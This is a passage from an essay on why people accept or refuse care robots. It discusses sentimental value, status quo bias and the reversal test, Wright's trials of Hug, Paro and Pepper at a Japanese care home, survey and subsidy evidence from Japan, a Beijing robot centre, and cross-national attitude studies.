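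That last point is convincing, but his description seems too broad. A new robot seal with large eyes may stir a resident's feelings as soon as it is unpacked, but so would every other seal in the delivery, and she would happily take any of them. After three years of stroking one seal, she may refuse to swap it for an identical one, though the new one is just as cute. Fletcher's definition explains the change because it ties sentimental value to history. On either account, an exact copy does not fully replace the original, and comparing the two machines' technical performance will not show why.

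### Cohen's defence of keeping what exists

The Marxist philosopher G. A. Cohen (2011), in *Rescuing conservatism*, argued for a general bias towards keeping valuable things, even when something more valuable could replace them. Someone may value a thing as the particular valuable thing it is, as a villager might value an old oak. Or she may value it for its special relation to her. Cohen's example of this was an eraser he had used since he became a lecturer and would not have exchanged for one in perfect condition. He also thought people should accept some things as given and not try to control or improve everything.

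In *Status Quo Bias, Rationality, and Conservatism about Value*, Nebel (2015) states the principle as a reason to preserve valuable things that exist now, even if we could replace them with things of equal or greater value. Someone who cares only about total value treats each thing as a container for it. Nebel gives the example of Job, whose children die and who later has ten more. Job still has reason to wish he had never lost the first children, however splendid the new ones are.

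The reason can be outweighed, and Cohen did not say how strong it is. *The Truth in Conservatism* (Harry, 2007) quotes an early version of the paper, in which Cohen told readers not to expect him to weigh this truth against others that conflict with it. The reason also applies only to what is valuable, so it gives a care home no grounds for preserving its carers' back pain.

Some of Cohen's cases may not need his principle. *Value Conservatism and its Challenge to Consequentialism* (Sass, 2021) points out that a consequentialist, who judges actions by how good their results are, can say that an object's history adds to its value, so the old thing may be more valuable than its replacement. Likewise, someone may refuse a new robot because she thinks it would not be better for her, given her history with the old one. Or she may accept that it would be better and still think she has reason to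 keep the old one. The first claim is easier to defend and is enough for most personal attachments.

### Robots that owners would not exchange

Sony launched AIBO, a robot dog, in 1999, stopped making it in 2006 and stopped repairing it in 2014. A-Fun, a firm founded by former Sony engineers, took over repairs, using parts from other AIBOs because nobody made new parts. The news agency AFP reported in 2015 that a Buddhist temple in Isumi, east of Tokyo, had held a funeral for 19 of the dogs. The total had reached about 800 by 2018, according to press reports. A-Fun took parts from the donated dogs only after the ceremony.

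The funerals certainly took place, since reporters attended them and photographed rows of robots with their owners' names attached. But they are weaker evidence of what owners in general felt, because Sony sold around 150,000 AIBOs, most of which never had a funeral, and A-Fun had a commercial interest in the publicity. The repairs also don't show that owners turned down a better robot dog, because Sony did not sell a new model until 2018, and until then owners had to choose between the old dog and none.

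Joel Garreau reported in the Washington Post in 2007 that a military bomb-disposal technician had brought the remains of his robot, Scooby-Doo, to a repair shop in Baghdad. An explosion had left little more than the head, on which someone had painted a record of the robot's missions. Ted Bogosh, who ran the shop, could offer a new robot, but the technician was upset and said he wanted Scooby-Doo back. Soldiers may prefer a familiar machine because they know its quirks, but this one would have needed so many new parts that familiarity can hardly explain the request.

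This is one man's recollection of one soldier, and Garreau probably chose it because it was striking. Better evidence about soldiers' feelings comes from Julie Carpenter, who interviewed 23 American bomb-disposal personnel for research at the University of Washington. Some had named their robots, and they described frustration, anger or sadness when a robot was destroyed. They also said these feelings did not affect how they used the robots. Her interviews are evidence that such attachments exist, but not that soldiers commonly refuse replacements.

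The evidence for vacuum robots is weaker. Kate Darling, who studies human–robot interaction at MIT, has repeated an account from iRobot, the maker of the Roomba, that some early customers who sent in a broken robot turned down a new one and asked for their own back. The company benefits from the story, and we don't learn from it how many customers were happy to take the new machine. Some of those who refused may have feared getting somebody else's reconditioned Roomba. Ja-Young Sung and colleagues interviewed 30 owners for *My Roomba Is Rambo* (2007) and found that some gave their robots names and genders and rearranged the furniture for them, but the researchers had sought out enthusiasts.

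So some people plausibly value a particular robot in a way that a newer one can't satisfy, though nobody has shown that many do. Whether this is sentimental value depends on the case. Scooby-Doo fits Fletcher's definition because the technician had used it during significant experiences. A widow's AIBO would fit if her husband used to play with it. The definition fits less well when an owner simply loves AIBO, because the robot is then the object of affection rather than a reminder of someone else.

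Levi Tenen, whose view Vu Ngoc discusses, thinks that people have reason to value a keepsake for its own sake when their love or admiration for the related person is warranted. The widow easily meets this condition. Vu Ngoc objects that, on this view, the keepsakes of a woman who loves a thoroughly bad man would have no sentimental value, however much they meant to her. It seems better to say that they have sentimental value for her, but that she may be wrong about the man. Similarly, an owner may be mistaken in thinking that AIBO misses her, but the robot dog can still have sentimental value for her because of the years they spent in the same house.

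Not every attachment is sensible. Fletcher borrows the philosopher Joel Feinberg's example of a man who wears a beloved old shirt in freezing gales. A technician who sent an unreliable robot towards a bomb out of loyalty to it would be making a worse mistake, because he would also endanger his colleagues.

### When the activity is what people value

Fletcher writes about objects and places but leaves open whether other things can have sentimental value. Nebel includes practices and traditions among the things we may have reason to preserve. This matters because most robots replace something people do, not something they own.

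Suppose a woman washes her elderly mother every Sunday, but she makes the water too hot and forgets behind the ears. A bathing robot keeps the water at 38 degrees and misses nothing. If the task is to get the mother clean, the robot does it better. But the mother looks forward to being washed by her daughter while they talk about the neighbours. A robot can't provide that, because the daughter is part of what the mother values.

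People can also value cooking for more than the meal it produces. A man who makes his wife's birthday dinner wants her to have a good meal, and he also wants to be the one who makes it. If a robot cooks a better one, he gets only part of what he wanted. Someone else may enjoy kneading dough for its own sake, whoever eats the bread. Farmers can value tending their animals in both ways, as an absorbing activity and as part of a relationship with the herd.

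A robot can change an activity without preventing it. The daughter can go on washing her mother and leave the robot in the cupboard, and sometimes that is enough. But a person may value an activity for its own sake only while somebody needs it done, just as someone may value the frying pan in Korsgaard's example for its own sake only while it fries. A farmer who milked one cow by hand next to a working milking robot might feel that he was playing at farming.

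This does not always happen. Shops sell good jumpers and people still knit, and a hand-knitted jumper may mean more to the person who gets it because nobody had to make it. The daughter's Sunday visits might also mean more once they were optional. But they might stop, particularly if she lives two hours away and has been telling herself that her mother needs the wash.

The relationship can also be a reason to use the robot. Another mother may find it humiliating to have her daughter wash her, and may prefer to spend Sunday playing cards with her. The daughter may also be exhausted. An engineer can't tell which of these families he is designing for by studying the washing alone.

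### Is this only status quo bias?

A manager might suspect that his staff simply prefer whatever they are used to, and psychologists have found plenty of evidence that people do this. In *The Reversal Test*, Bostrom and Ord (2006) describe an experiment in which students filled in a questionnaire and received either a mug or a large bar of chocolate, assigned at random. All could then swap. Since the items were assigned by chance, about half the students should have received the one they liked less, yet about 90% kept what they had. This is the endowment effect, the tendency to value a thing more once you own it.

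Bostrom and Ord concede that the students may not have been irrational. If they had grown fond of their mugs, it was sensible to keep them. This explanation works less well for the Californian electricity customers in another study they cite, because few people are likely to grow fond of an unreliable electricity supply. One group had much more reliable service than the other, and researchers asked both to choose among six combinations of reliability and price. In the group with reliable service, 60.2% chose what they already had and 5.7% chose the cheaper, less reliable service that the other group had. In the group with unreliable service, 58.3% chose what they already had and 5.8% chose the other group's reliable service.

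Sentimental value differs from the endowment effect in the mug experiment, because the mugs had no history and another of the same kind would presumably have done as well. One way to tell the two apart is to ask what the person would do after losing the thing. If the woman's knife went to a charity shop by mistake, she would probably buy it back, even if she had since got a sharper one. A student who lost his mug on the bus might make little effort to get it back.

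### The reversal test

Bostrom and Ord propose a test for bias and apply it to the claim that making people more intelligent would have bad consequences overall, even if it were medically safe. They ask anyone who believes this whether making people less intelligent would be good. Most would say no, so they must think the present level is better than any slightly higher or lower one. That would be a coincidence, because most possible levels are not better than the levels on both sides of them. Unless they can explain why the present level is, we have reason to suspect that they favour it because it is the present one.

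Suppose machines do about a fifth of the physical work in a care home, and the staff oppose a robot that would raise this to a quarter. The test is whether they would like the share to fall. If they would, they are not biased towards the present arrangement, though their view may be wrong for other reasons. If they oppose a change in either direction, they need to explain why a fifth is right.

They may have a good explanation. The machines might do the laundry and the floors, leaving carers to wash and dress people, which some carers value as a way of showing respect. Giving the machines slightly more work would then take away some of that personal care, while giving them slightly less would return some chores. The boundary between the two kinds of work just happens to fall at "a fifth".

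Training and disruption can also justify refusing a better machine. Bostrom and Ord warn that people exaggerate such difficulties, which come once, while the benefits may last. Their warning has less force for a 93-year-old woman who would need three months to get used to a new machine. They also argue that uncertainty alone doesn't favour refusal, since the results could be better than expected. A home that is unsure can often borrow the robot for a month to find out.

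Nebel lists several other explanations that critics of status quo bias regard as irrelevant. A carer can't meet the challenge merely by saying that the home has always lifted people by hand, or that it spent a lot of money on the old hoists. Pointing out that the new robot would involve some losses isn't enough either, if the gains would outweigh them.

Bostrom and Ord also offer a double reversal test, in which something first pushes the level down and people act to restore it. Suppose carers normally help each resident out of bed twice a day. Half the carers leave, so the home brings in lifting robots to keep residents getting up twice a day. A year later the home has enough carers again, and if it kept the robots it could get everyone up three times a day. If the staff would keep them, that is strong evidence that the home should have bought them in the first place. If the staff would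 put them away because they want to do the lifting themselves, inertia does not explain the refusal, since the robots are by then part of the normal routine. The test is less conclusive when the objection is training costs, because a manager who refused the robots for that reason could consistently keep them once everyone had learned to use them.

### Which refusals survive

The reversal test works best for things that come in degrees, and a robot's identity does not. The technician in Baghdad would presumably have refused a worse robot as well as a better one, but he could explain that neither would have been Scooby-Doo. He may still show status quo bias in Nebel's sense, which covers any tendency to prefer something because it is the existing state of affairs. Bostrom and Ord count only irrational preferences as status quo bias, but on Nebel's view such a preference can be fully rational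 if it responds to a reason to preserve something valuable.

This answer could make the test too easy to pass, since almost anyone can claim that an existing practice is valuable. The person refusing should therefore be able to say what is valuable about it. Nebel gives the example of Coca-Cola, which replaced its drink in 1985 with a sweeter one that had done much better in blind tastings. Customers protested so strongly that the company brought the old drink back. Nebel doubts that the old formula was valuable for its own sake, though he allows that some people may have seen it as part of their culture. Someone who objected only because the recipe had changed would have a weak case.

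The woman with the knife has a good reason to refuse a sharper one, and so does the mother who wants her daughter to wash her, if the daughter is willing. A carer who says only that lifting by hand is how things are done has not yet given a reason, though she may have one she finds hard to put into words. Nebel calls the help that Cohen's principle gives "partial" because even a good reason to refuse a change may be outweighed by stronger reasons for it. A carer may value lifting residents by hand and still have more reason to use the robot if another year of lifting would ruin her back.

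## What happened when care robots were put to use?

James Wright observed a trial of Hug at a Japanese care home that also tried two other robots. People there reacted differently to each one. The home, which he calls Sakura, is publicly funded and is in Kanagawa Prefecture, next to Tokyo. In a 2019 article, Wright says it had 37 care staff and 80 residents. The residents' average age was 89, more than half used wheelchairs, and almost all had some dementia or a serious physical disability.

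Before his seven months at the Sakura care home, Wright spent three months with the engineers who ran Japan's national care robot project. At Sakura, he first watched staff care for residents without robots. The home then tested Hug to lift people, Paro to comfort them and Pepper to lead their recreation. The trials lasted six weeks, according to the anthropologist Anne Allison's (2024) review of *Robots Won't Save Japan*, Wright's book about the project. Afterward, the manager decided that none of the robots had saved his staff enough work, and the home did not keep them.

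### Hug

Staff at Sakura made eight lifts a day for each resident who needed lifting, according to Marshall (2023), in *Review of Wright, James. Robots Won’t Save Japan*. Allison reports 400 lifts a day, which is probably the total for the home, since it equals eight lifts each for 50 of the 80 residents. Hug, which Marshall compares to a small forklift truck, was supposed to do the heavy part of this work.

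The robot had faults that would have annoyed any carer, whatever her values. The roboticist Andrew Hundt (2024) notes in *Can 'Robots Won't Save Japan' Save Robotics?* that carers had to move the robot whenever they wanted to move a resident. It was too large for some of the rooms and corridors, where it could block everyone's way, and it didn't allow for differences in people's bodies. A smaller robot, or one in every bedroom, might have solved much of this.

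Other objections would have remained. Carers and residents usually joked and gossiped during a lift, and Hug left less opportunity for that. Carers often described good care with the word *yorisou*, which Danely translates as "snuggling up". Wright told Danely that the robots increased the distance between carers and residents. Some carers also felt that Hug made their work less dignified. Allison reports that the slow pace of human care was a main reason they liked the job, so they might have liked a faster Hug even less.

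Hug's faults and the carers' values both counted against it, so we can't tell how many carers would have refused a version that fitted the corridors. Six weeks is also a short time to get used to a machine. The staff, rather than the residents, called the robot disrespectful to residents. Allison says some residents didn't mind the robots or were glad of them, and that the complaints about losing the personal touch came from the carers.

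### Paro

Paro, the robotic seal, responds to touch and sound much like a small cat or dog, and residents seem to have liked it best of the three. A woman with dementia, whom Wright calls Ito, was fond of animals and became very attached to it. She wanted to eat with it and take it back to her room, and she spoke to other people less.

Staff disagreed about whether this was good for Ito. Some thought Paro stimulated her. Others felt uneasy when they saw her with it and worried that it made her dementia worse by encouraging her to withdraw from everyone else. Their worry differed from the common objection that robot pets deceive people with dementia.

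Hundt argues that this account underrates Paro because it describes Ito's behaviour and the staff's opinions but not her own experience. She may have been losing touch with people, but she may also have been getting some relief from them. Lights and background noise can overwhelm both people with dementia and autistic people, and some care home residents are autistic but undiagnosed. Stroking the seal might calm such a resident, and taking it to her room might give her an acceptable excuse to leave a crowd. If so, a carer who took Paro away and urged her to socialise would remove that relief and add to the strain.

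Hundt relies on Wright's account of Ito and raises autism only as a possibility. His objection doesn't depend on it, because the same behaviour could mean that she was lonely, contented or overwhelmed, and a carer's unease is poor evidence of which it was. Ito made it clear that she wanted the seal. A desire theorist would count that in Paro's favour, unless Ito would have wanted something else had she understood her situation better. A list theorist would also ask how much human company she lost.

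To support his view, Hundt cites research by Hung and colleagues in which people with dementia in a hospital found Paro calming and companionable, and some said or showed that it helped them connect with others. An earlier review by the same group lists barriers to using Paro, including price, extra work for staff, stigma and worries about infection. Hundt accepts these barriers and wants researchers to compare robots with alternatives without robots. He doesn't conclude that homes should buy Paro.

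A soft toy would be an obvious alternative to Paro, the robotic seal. A trial could give some residents Paro, others the same seal with its motors switched off, and others neither, and record how agitated the residents were and how much they talked to people. Interviews with people who like Paro can't separate the effect of its movements from the comfort of holding something soft or the attention of the carer who brings it.

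The manager at Sakura judged Paro, like the other two robots, by whether it saved work. That was reasonable given his staffing problem, but saving work had little to do with why residents liked the seal. Activities that save little work, such as a choir's visit, can still be worthwhile for residents.

### Pepper

The French company Aldebaran, which the Japanese conglomerate SoftBank acquired in 2013, designed the humanoid Pepper for the Japanese market. At Sakura, Pepper led recreation, including a set exercise routine based on the work of a leisure researcher. The manager was also keen for it to sing the national anthem or local songs, but nobody could choose the songs on the trial model. Singing was a large part of life at Sakura, with frequent karaoke, weekly music therapy and visits from a volunteer chorus.

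A later trial called CARESSES addressed this fault by giving Pepper conversation suited to each resident's culture. But on Marshall's reading of Wright's book, residents got little out of the robots unless staff took part at the same time, and a better repertoire would not have solved that problem. A carer who has to stand beside Pepper and encourage people to join in might as well lead the exercises herself.

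Besides demonstrating the movements, a carer leading a session can notice that someone who normally joins in is sitting quietly. Carers often sense such small changes before a health crisis. Wright told Danely that engineers tended to treat care as a series of separate physical and verbal tasks, a view he calls "algorithmic care". A machine can perform a listed task well and still leave out parts of care that nobody thought to list, such as noticing these changes.

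In his 2019 article, Wright concludes that the three robots did not replace human work, and that they raised the home's costs and added to the carers' tasks. The carers were not hostile to technology in general. They used tablets to keep records, and the home later bought the robot vacuum cleaners.

### How many homes use care robots?

Like Sakura, other homes gave up on their robots. Wright interviewed managers and staff at several other Japanese homes that had bought care robots, and found substantial evidence that people largely stopped using them within a few months. *Robotic devices and ICT in long-term care in Japan* (Vogt and König, 2021) describes visits to four homes in early 2019. Staff were reluctant to use robots, which often needed extra adjustment, but record-keeping software did save time. Each visit lasted about half a day and the interviews were with managers, so the study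 is better evidence of what the homes had tried than of how carers felt.

According to Wright's book, about 10% of more than 9,000 care institutions in Japan had introduced any kind of care robot in 2019. Marshall reports that fewer than half of the care staff at the institutions with robots found them useful.

Japan's health ministry surveyed care providers again from September to November 2025, and 35% replied. It reported the results separately for each device. The first column of figures below covers homes and other services where people live or stay overnight. The other two cover every kind of provider that had bought the device.

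| Device | Residential providers that had it | Buyers that no longer used it | Average price, yen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring device | 47.2% | 1.8% | 254,000 |
| Bathing aid | 26.2% | 2.7% | 3,318,000 |
| Transfer aid | 15.8% | 18.7% | 570,000 |
| Communication robot | 2.9% | 18.8% | 394,000 |

Monitoring devices had spread quickly, from 30.0% of residential providers in the 2022 financial year. Actu Alt Plus reported higher figures for bed sensors and lower ones for transfer aids, but monitoring was far ahead there too. These percentages aren't directly comparable with Wright's 10%, which was for any robot at any kind of institution. The ministry's combined figure, about 90% for the main type of nursing home, includes record-keeping software and staff intercoms, which few people would call robots.

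Price alone doesn't explain the differences. Bathing aids cost almost six times as much as transfer aids, yet more homes had them and very few had stopped using them. About 84% of the providers that had bought a transfer aid said it had reduced the strain on staff, but nearly a fifth had stopped using theirs. The survey doesn't give their reasons. Some may have shared Sakura's objections, and others may have found that the machine was too far away when staff needed it.

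Among the 1,292 providers with none of the technologies on the ministry's list, 68% gave the purchase price as a reason, 30% expected trouble with storage, preparation and upkeep, and 8% reported reluctance to use them. The last figure may understate how much values matter, because the survey went to care providers, whose managers may not know or share their carers' objections. Many providers also don't lift anyone, and carers can't easily tell whether they mind a lifting robot before they have worked with one.

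The government now concentrates its subsidies on monitoring devices, record-keeping software and intercoms because, according to a ministry paper of August 2026, these have been shown to save working time. A robot that mainly reduced strain on carers' backs or cheered up residents would get no priority under that criterion.

### The subsidy study

*Robots and labor in the service sector* (Eggleston, Iizuka and colleagues, 2026), a study led from Stanford University, reached a more favourable conclusion about care robots than Wright did. It analysed 857 nursing homes that answered a national survey in 2017, and 26% of them had at least one robot, most often a monitoring device. Wright's figure for 2019 is lower, at 10%, probably because it includes providers other than nursing homes.

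The homes with robots employed 47.7 care workers on average and those without employed 40.4, but this doesn't show that robots increased staffing. The homes with robots also had more residents who needed a lot of care and were more likely to have a human resources manager. An unmeasured difference could also make robots appear to reduce staffing. For example, if homes buy robots because they can't find staff, a simple comparison will associate robots with unfilled posts.

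Eggleston and colleagues therefore used differences in subsidies between prefectures. From 2015 the central government gave each prefecture money to improve care, and some prefectures spent part of it on helping homes buy robots, usually by paying half the price up to 100,000 yen (about $1,000). Similar homes might face different prices only because they were in different prefectures. Stanford University's *How robots are easing Japan's elder care worker shortage* calls this a "geographic nudge". Economists call it an instrument, which is something that changes whether a home gets a robot but doesn't otherwise affect the outcome they are studying.

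Eggleston and colleagues first estimated how much the subsidies affected robot purchases. For every extra robot per nursing home that a prefecture planned to subsidise, a home's chance of having a robot rose by about 43 percentage points. They then related staffing only to the differences in robot use that the subsidies predicted.

As an invented example, suppose that homes in prefectures with generous subsidies are 10 percentage points more likely to have a robot and employ 3% more carers on average. If subsidies affect staffing only through robots, the whole 3% must come from the one home in ten that bought a robot because of the subsidy. Those homes must therefore have gained about 30% more carers on average.

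Eggleston and colleagues estimate that getting a robot increased the number of care workers by 28% and of nurses by 39%. All of the growth was among non-regular staff, who often work part-time or on temporary contracts and have fewer benefits. Robots also made managers about 26 percentage points less likely to call staff retention a problem. That estimate is imprecise (95% confidence interval roughly 2 to 50 points), and the effect on actual staff turnover was not statistically significant.

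The design assumes that subsidies affected staffing only through robot adoption. That assumption would fail if prefectures that were keen on robots were also better at helping homes to recruit. Eggleston and colleagues found similar labour market conditions in prefectures with and without robot subsidies, and they adjusted for other subsidies, including those for hiring. These checks make the assumption more believable, but no check can prove it.

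The size of the staffing effect is another reason for caution. Eggleston and colleagues say that robots roughly doubled the number of non-regular care workers, from an average of about 12, but an exact conversion of their logarithmic estimate gives nearly three times as many. That is a large effect for devices that were mostly bed sensors, especially since the homes' revenue did not grow measurably. Homes may have replaced full-time carers with several people on shorter hours. Eggleston and colleagues had no data on hours, and they accept that the total amount of care may not have changed.

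Earlier versions of the study also had partly different results. Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (Stanford HAI) advertised a talk on one version, in which robots had little effect on overall staffing and increased turnover among regular care workers. *Robots and Labor in the Service Sector* (Eggleston, Lee and Iizuka, 2021), another version, found that robots lowered the monthly wages of regular nurses. The result that all the versions share is more work for non-regular staff.

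This result fits part of what Wright expected. He thought robots might make it easier to employ migrant carers, who would have less need to know the songs and exercises if a machine led them. He also thought the work would become less secure and less valued. Eggleston and colleagues found that 21% of homes with robots employed foreign workers, compared with 14% of homes without them, but found no sign that the robots were the cause. Wright may have been more accurate about job security. Whether less secure work is bad for carers depends on the person, since some may want a permanent job so they can pay rent, while those with young children may prefer part-time shifts.

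### What did residents gain?

The subsidy study did not directly measure how residents fared. Eggleston and colleagues suggest that more nurses per resident and fewer retention problems may mean better care. That is plausible, but with more carers per resident, each carer could also know her less well.

A later study by an overlapping group, Lee, Iizuka and Eggleston's *Robots and Labor in Nursing Homes*, is more informative. It followed Japanese homes between 2020 and 2022 and found that those with robots restrained residents less and had fewer residents with pressure ulcers, the sores people get from lying or sitting too long in one position. Every plausible theory of well-being counts these as gains, so there is no conflict of values to settle. The evidence is only correlational, however, and well-run homes may have been more likely both to buy robots and to prevent sores. Robots could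 plausibly reduce restraint, because staff may feel less need to restrain a resident who is likely to fall if a sensor tells them when she gets up.

Lee and colleagues also found that carers in these homes put more of their effort into "human touch" tasks. Wright saw the opposite at Sakura, where looking after the robots took carers away from residents. The type of robot probably explains much of this difference. A bed sensor stays in place and does nothing until someone moves, whereas a carer has to fetch Hug, position it and put it away again.

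Monitoring may also reduce contact. In a Japanese government survey that Eggleston and colleagues cite, 32% of workers who had used monitoring robots said they visited residents' rooms less often. In the ministry's 2025 survey, 36% of providers that used monitoring devices had cut the number of regular night rounds, and 40% had replaced rounds with visits based on each resident's condition. Only 3% had reduced the number of staff on duty at night. These figures don't distinguish between light sleepers, who may be glad that nobody opens their door at night, and residents without visitors, who might be lying awake hoping that somebody will.

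The answers also depend on whom researchers ask. In a 2020 survey of more than 700 nursing home managers, 72% agreed that monitoring robots relieved workers' mental stress, but only 42% of the workers in the government survey said the robots had reduced their own psychological burden. The two surveys asked different questions, so the gap may be smaller than it looks. None of these figures came from residents, who are harder to survey, particularly if they have dementia. One care worker told De Togni, whose article appeared in Asia Times, that some older people found the machines helpful while others found them confusing and frustrating.

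### A Beijing centre that sends robots back

In March 2026 a centre for older people opened on the southern outskirts of Beijing to try out robots as well as provide services. The Straits Times' *‘You don’t feel so alone’*, which reprints a report from the Chinese state newspaper China Daily, says the centre has used 43 robots from 24 companies. About 10 of the robots have gone back for changes after feedback from users.

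The most expensive failure in the report was a life-size humanoid modelled on the Song dynasty poet Su Dongpo, which recited verse and chatted about food. It cost more than 600,000 yuan, and the centre removed it within days because almost nobody used it. Zhuang, an 80-year-old visitor, was sorry to see it go because it had told him how to make Dongpo pork and composed a poem with him. The robot seems to have done what its designers intended, and nobody in the report found it offensive, but most visitors had no use for it after trying it once.

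The massage robots, by contrast, are fully booked every day. A 71-year-old woman named Wang said that a human masseur felt more natural, but the machine pressed one spot very precisely. This suggests that older people don't always object to being touched by a machine, at least when they have chosen the treatment and can get up and leave. The robots also don't appear to deprive anyone of a human therapist, since the centre's therapists are fully booked too and one therapist can supervise three or four machines at once.

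Feedback also changed an exoskeleton, a powered frame that helps the wearer walk. Its developers had concentrated on level ground until an 80-year-old user told them he needed help with stairs. At Sakura, by contrast, Wright found very little connection between the engineers who ran the national project and the robots' intended users. The carers had a finished machine for six weeks, so they could refuse it but had little chance to improve it.

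The Beijing report is weak evidence that the robots benefit people. Much of the praise comes from the centre's operator and its suppliers, and a robot massage costs 68 yuan an hour, well below the market rate. The visitors are also healthier than Sakura's residents, since some of them cross the city by bus to get there. One visitor, 74-year-old Ms Ren, comes for lunch, which is partly cooked by a robot, and had not yet tried the exoskeletons or the massage machines.

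### Which robots did people refuse, and why?

Hug is the clearest case of a robot that people refused partly because of their values. Carers minded losing the touch and talk that went with lifting, and a smaller machine would not have restored them. Hug also had serious faults, which could also have led people to refuse it.

Ito and some other residents welcomed Paro, but some of the carers objected to it out of concern for Ito. Sakura stopped using Paro because it didn't save enough work, which doesn't show that it was bad for residents. The main problem with Pepper was that it needed a carer's help to do a carer's job. The problem with the Su Dongpo robot was a lack of demand.

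Vacuum cleaners, bed sensors and massage machines were better received. The vacuum cleaners took over a job that carers were glad to give up, the sensors let many homes drop some night rounds, and the massage machines gave massages that human therapists no longer had time to give. None of these machines took over work that a carer and a resident both enjoyed. Lifting at Sakura was hard on carers' backs, but many carers also found it one of the best parts of the job. The engineers had counted it only as a physical burden.

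## How far do cultures differ, and does fitting a robot to a culture help?

The carers at Sakura turned down Hug, although many people believe Japan is unusually fond of robots. If attitudes to care robots depended mostly on nationality, manufacturers could design one robot for Japan and another for Finland. Separate designs would help less if people in the same country disagreed as much as people in different countries, or if attitudes depended more on the robot's job than on nationality.

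### Are Japanese people unusually fond of robots?

Some evidence suggests that attitudes to care robots differ between cultures. *Assessing the Acceptability of a Humanoid Robot for Alzheimer's Disease* (2021) describes a survey of care staff in Finland and Japan by Coco and colleagues. The Japanese staff generally rated robots as more useful, and more of the Finnish staff showed fear about bringing robots into care.

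In 2007 the roboticist Christoph Bartneck and colleagues published a survey of 467 people in seven countries about their negative attitudes to robots. The Americans were the most positive, and the Japanese were less positive than the stereotype suggests. About half of the respondents came from online communities devoted to AIBO, so they were not typical of their countries.

Japanese nursing homes were also slow to buy robots. The World Economic Forum's *What we can learn from Japan's adoption of robots* (2021) reports that 17.6% of them used any kind of robot in 2016, and still only about a quarter did a year later. But price and storage also put homes off, so slow purchases are weak evidence of how fond people are of robots.

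Surveys in Japan often find that most people approve of care robots. In a government survey of 3,000 people aged 20 to 74, 73.7% endorsed robots that help carers communicate with the people they look after, according to Qazinform's *Over 70% in Japan favor AI-assisted medical services*. This result can't show that Japanese people are unusual, because nobody asked people elsewhere the same question.

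The economist Bertrand Achou and colleagues offered 4,314 Japanese people aged 55 to 75 a choice between two imaginary nursing homes, according to their abstract, quoted in *Do the elderly prefer robotic care?* (Cowen, 2026). People provided all the care in one home. The other was identical except that robots and information technology provided a large share of one kind of care. Respondents chose the home with robots 65% of the time, and on average would have paid 8% more than the typical fee for it.

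Both this result and the finding that about three quarters of households would refuse a cheap cooking robot come from online surveys in Japan. Much of the difference between them is probably explained by the alternative to the robot. Someone who refuses a cooking robot can go on cooking or ask a spouse to do it, while in a nursing home the alternative is usually care from a stranger.

Many Japanese people seem to find a stranger's help awkward. *ロボットの身体介護に8割以上が肯定的*, an article on the Japanese website nippon.com, reports a survey by Orix Living, which runs housing for older people. The survey counted 84.3% of respondents as positive about physical care from a robot, but only 13.1% wanted it. The other 71.2% would accept it if it were recommended. Asked why, 51.3% of those in favour said they wouldn't have to worry about a robot's feelings. Another 27.2% would have preferred human hands but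 would have felt they were imposing.

Older people outside Japan do not necessarily find robots alarming. In *Perception of Social Robots as Communication Partners in Healthcare for Older Adults*, Yamamoto, Mayer and colleagues (2026) had 35 Germans aged 70 and over talk to a small humanoid robot and to a person, and found no significant difference in overall stress. The study was small and could have missed a modest difference, and an experimenter in another room chose the robot's replies from a script. Japanese care staff may well be keener on robots than Finnish care staff, but there is little evidence that Japanese people in general are unusually fond of them.

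### Japan, Ireland and Finland

A team led from Chiba University gave the same 48-item questionnaire to older people and carers in three countries. The items covered familiarity with robots, what matters in a home-care robot, what it should do and which uses are ethical. The team analysed answers from 525 people in Japan, 163 in Ireland and 170 in Finland, looking for factors associated with willingness to use a robot at home (Chiba University, *Empowering Older Adults with Home-Care Robots*, 2024).

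In every country, willingness was associated with wanting to take part in research and development, following news about robots and already having a good impression of them. Each country also had a factor of its own: convenience in Japan, design in Finland, and in Ireland the robot's ability to alert family and support staff to an unexpected change in the older person.

The results show which people within each country were more willing, but they do not rank the countries. It would also be rash to build a different robot for each country based on them. With 48 items and three countries, some differences will turn up by chance, and weaker links are easier to detect in Japan because the sample there was three times as large. Chiba University connects the Finnish result with the worldwide fame of Finnish design. That may be right, but a similar explanation would have been available if design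 had stood out in Japan instead. The survey is also no reason to leave the alert out of the Finnish model, since nothing in it suggests that Finns don't want to know when their mother has fallen.

An earlier study by the same group found more agreement between countries. According to BioEdge (2026), concerns in all of them clustered around the collection of personal information, its use in care, its reuse for other purposes, and taking part in research. The clusters may partly reflect what the questionnaire asked about.

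### The United States, Mexico and Chile

Londoño, Baumann and colleagues (2026) give enough detail in *Human-Centered Reflections on Care Robots* to compare differences between countries, tasks and individuals. They used Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, to recruit 298 people with experience of health work or links to it. Of these, 152 lived in the United States and answered in English, and 146 lived in Mexico or Chile and answered in Spanish. Everyone watched videos of four robots: one that delivers supplies, one that lifts patients into bed, one that measures vital signs such as blood pressure, and an exoskeleton that helps patients walk.

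Participants rated each robot on scales from 1 to 7. The table shows each group's average ratings across the four robots. The fourth column gives the difference between the best-rated and worst-rated robots when both groups count equally. The last column gives the standard deviation, which measures how far individuals typically were from their group's average.

| Measure | United States | Mexico and Chile | Gap between best and worst robot | Standard deviation within a group |
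|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usefulness at work | 4.89 | 5.32 | 0.31 | 1.5 |
| Attitude to using it | 5.34 | 5.93 | 0.29 | 1.3 |
| Intention to use it | 4.52 | 3.68 | 0.32 | 2.0 |
| Ethical judgement | 5.98 | 6.22 | 0.35 | 1.1 |
| Overall rating | 5.78 | 6.25 | 0.55 | 1.4 |

On every measure, individuals within a group differed far more than the two groups did. The largest gap between the groups was about 0.8 points, for intention to use the robots. If the answers followed a bell curve, a randomly chosen American would have a stronger intention than a randomly chosen Mexican or Chilean about 62% of the time, compared with 50% if the groups did not differ.

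Londoño and colleagues emphasise that acceptance depends on the task, but their figures support this only weakly. In their main statistical tests, the type of robot accounted for at most 1.6% of the variation in any measure, and the country group for at most 4.9%. Most of the rest came from differences between individuals or noise in their answers. However, the four robots were all fairly practical machines, and a robot companion might have divided opinion more.

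The Mexicans and Chileans liked the robots more than the Americans did but were less likely to expect to use them. The questions about intention covered the next 12 or 24 months, and many participants in Mexico and Chile mentioned high prices and unequal access to technology. A nurse in a small Chilean clinic may love the exoskeleton but give a low score for intention because she knows her employer will never buy one. Fitting the robot better to her culture would not raise that score. The higher scores for attitude are also hard to interpret, because people in some countries may be readier than others to use the top of a seven-point scale.

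The written answers show how people can share a value and apply it differently. Participants in the United States who worried about fairness tended to mean that a robot's software might discriminate against some patients, while those in Mexico and Chile usually meant that poorer hospitals couldn't afford the robot. Both concerns are recognisably about fairness, so the difference is weak evidence for relativism.

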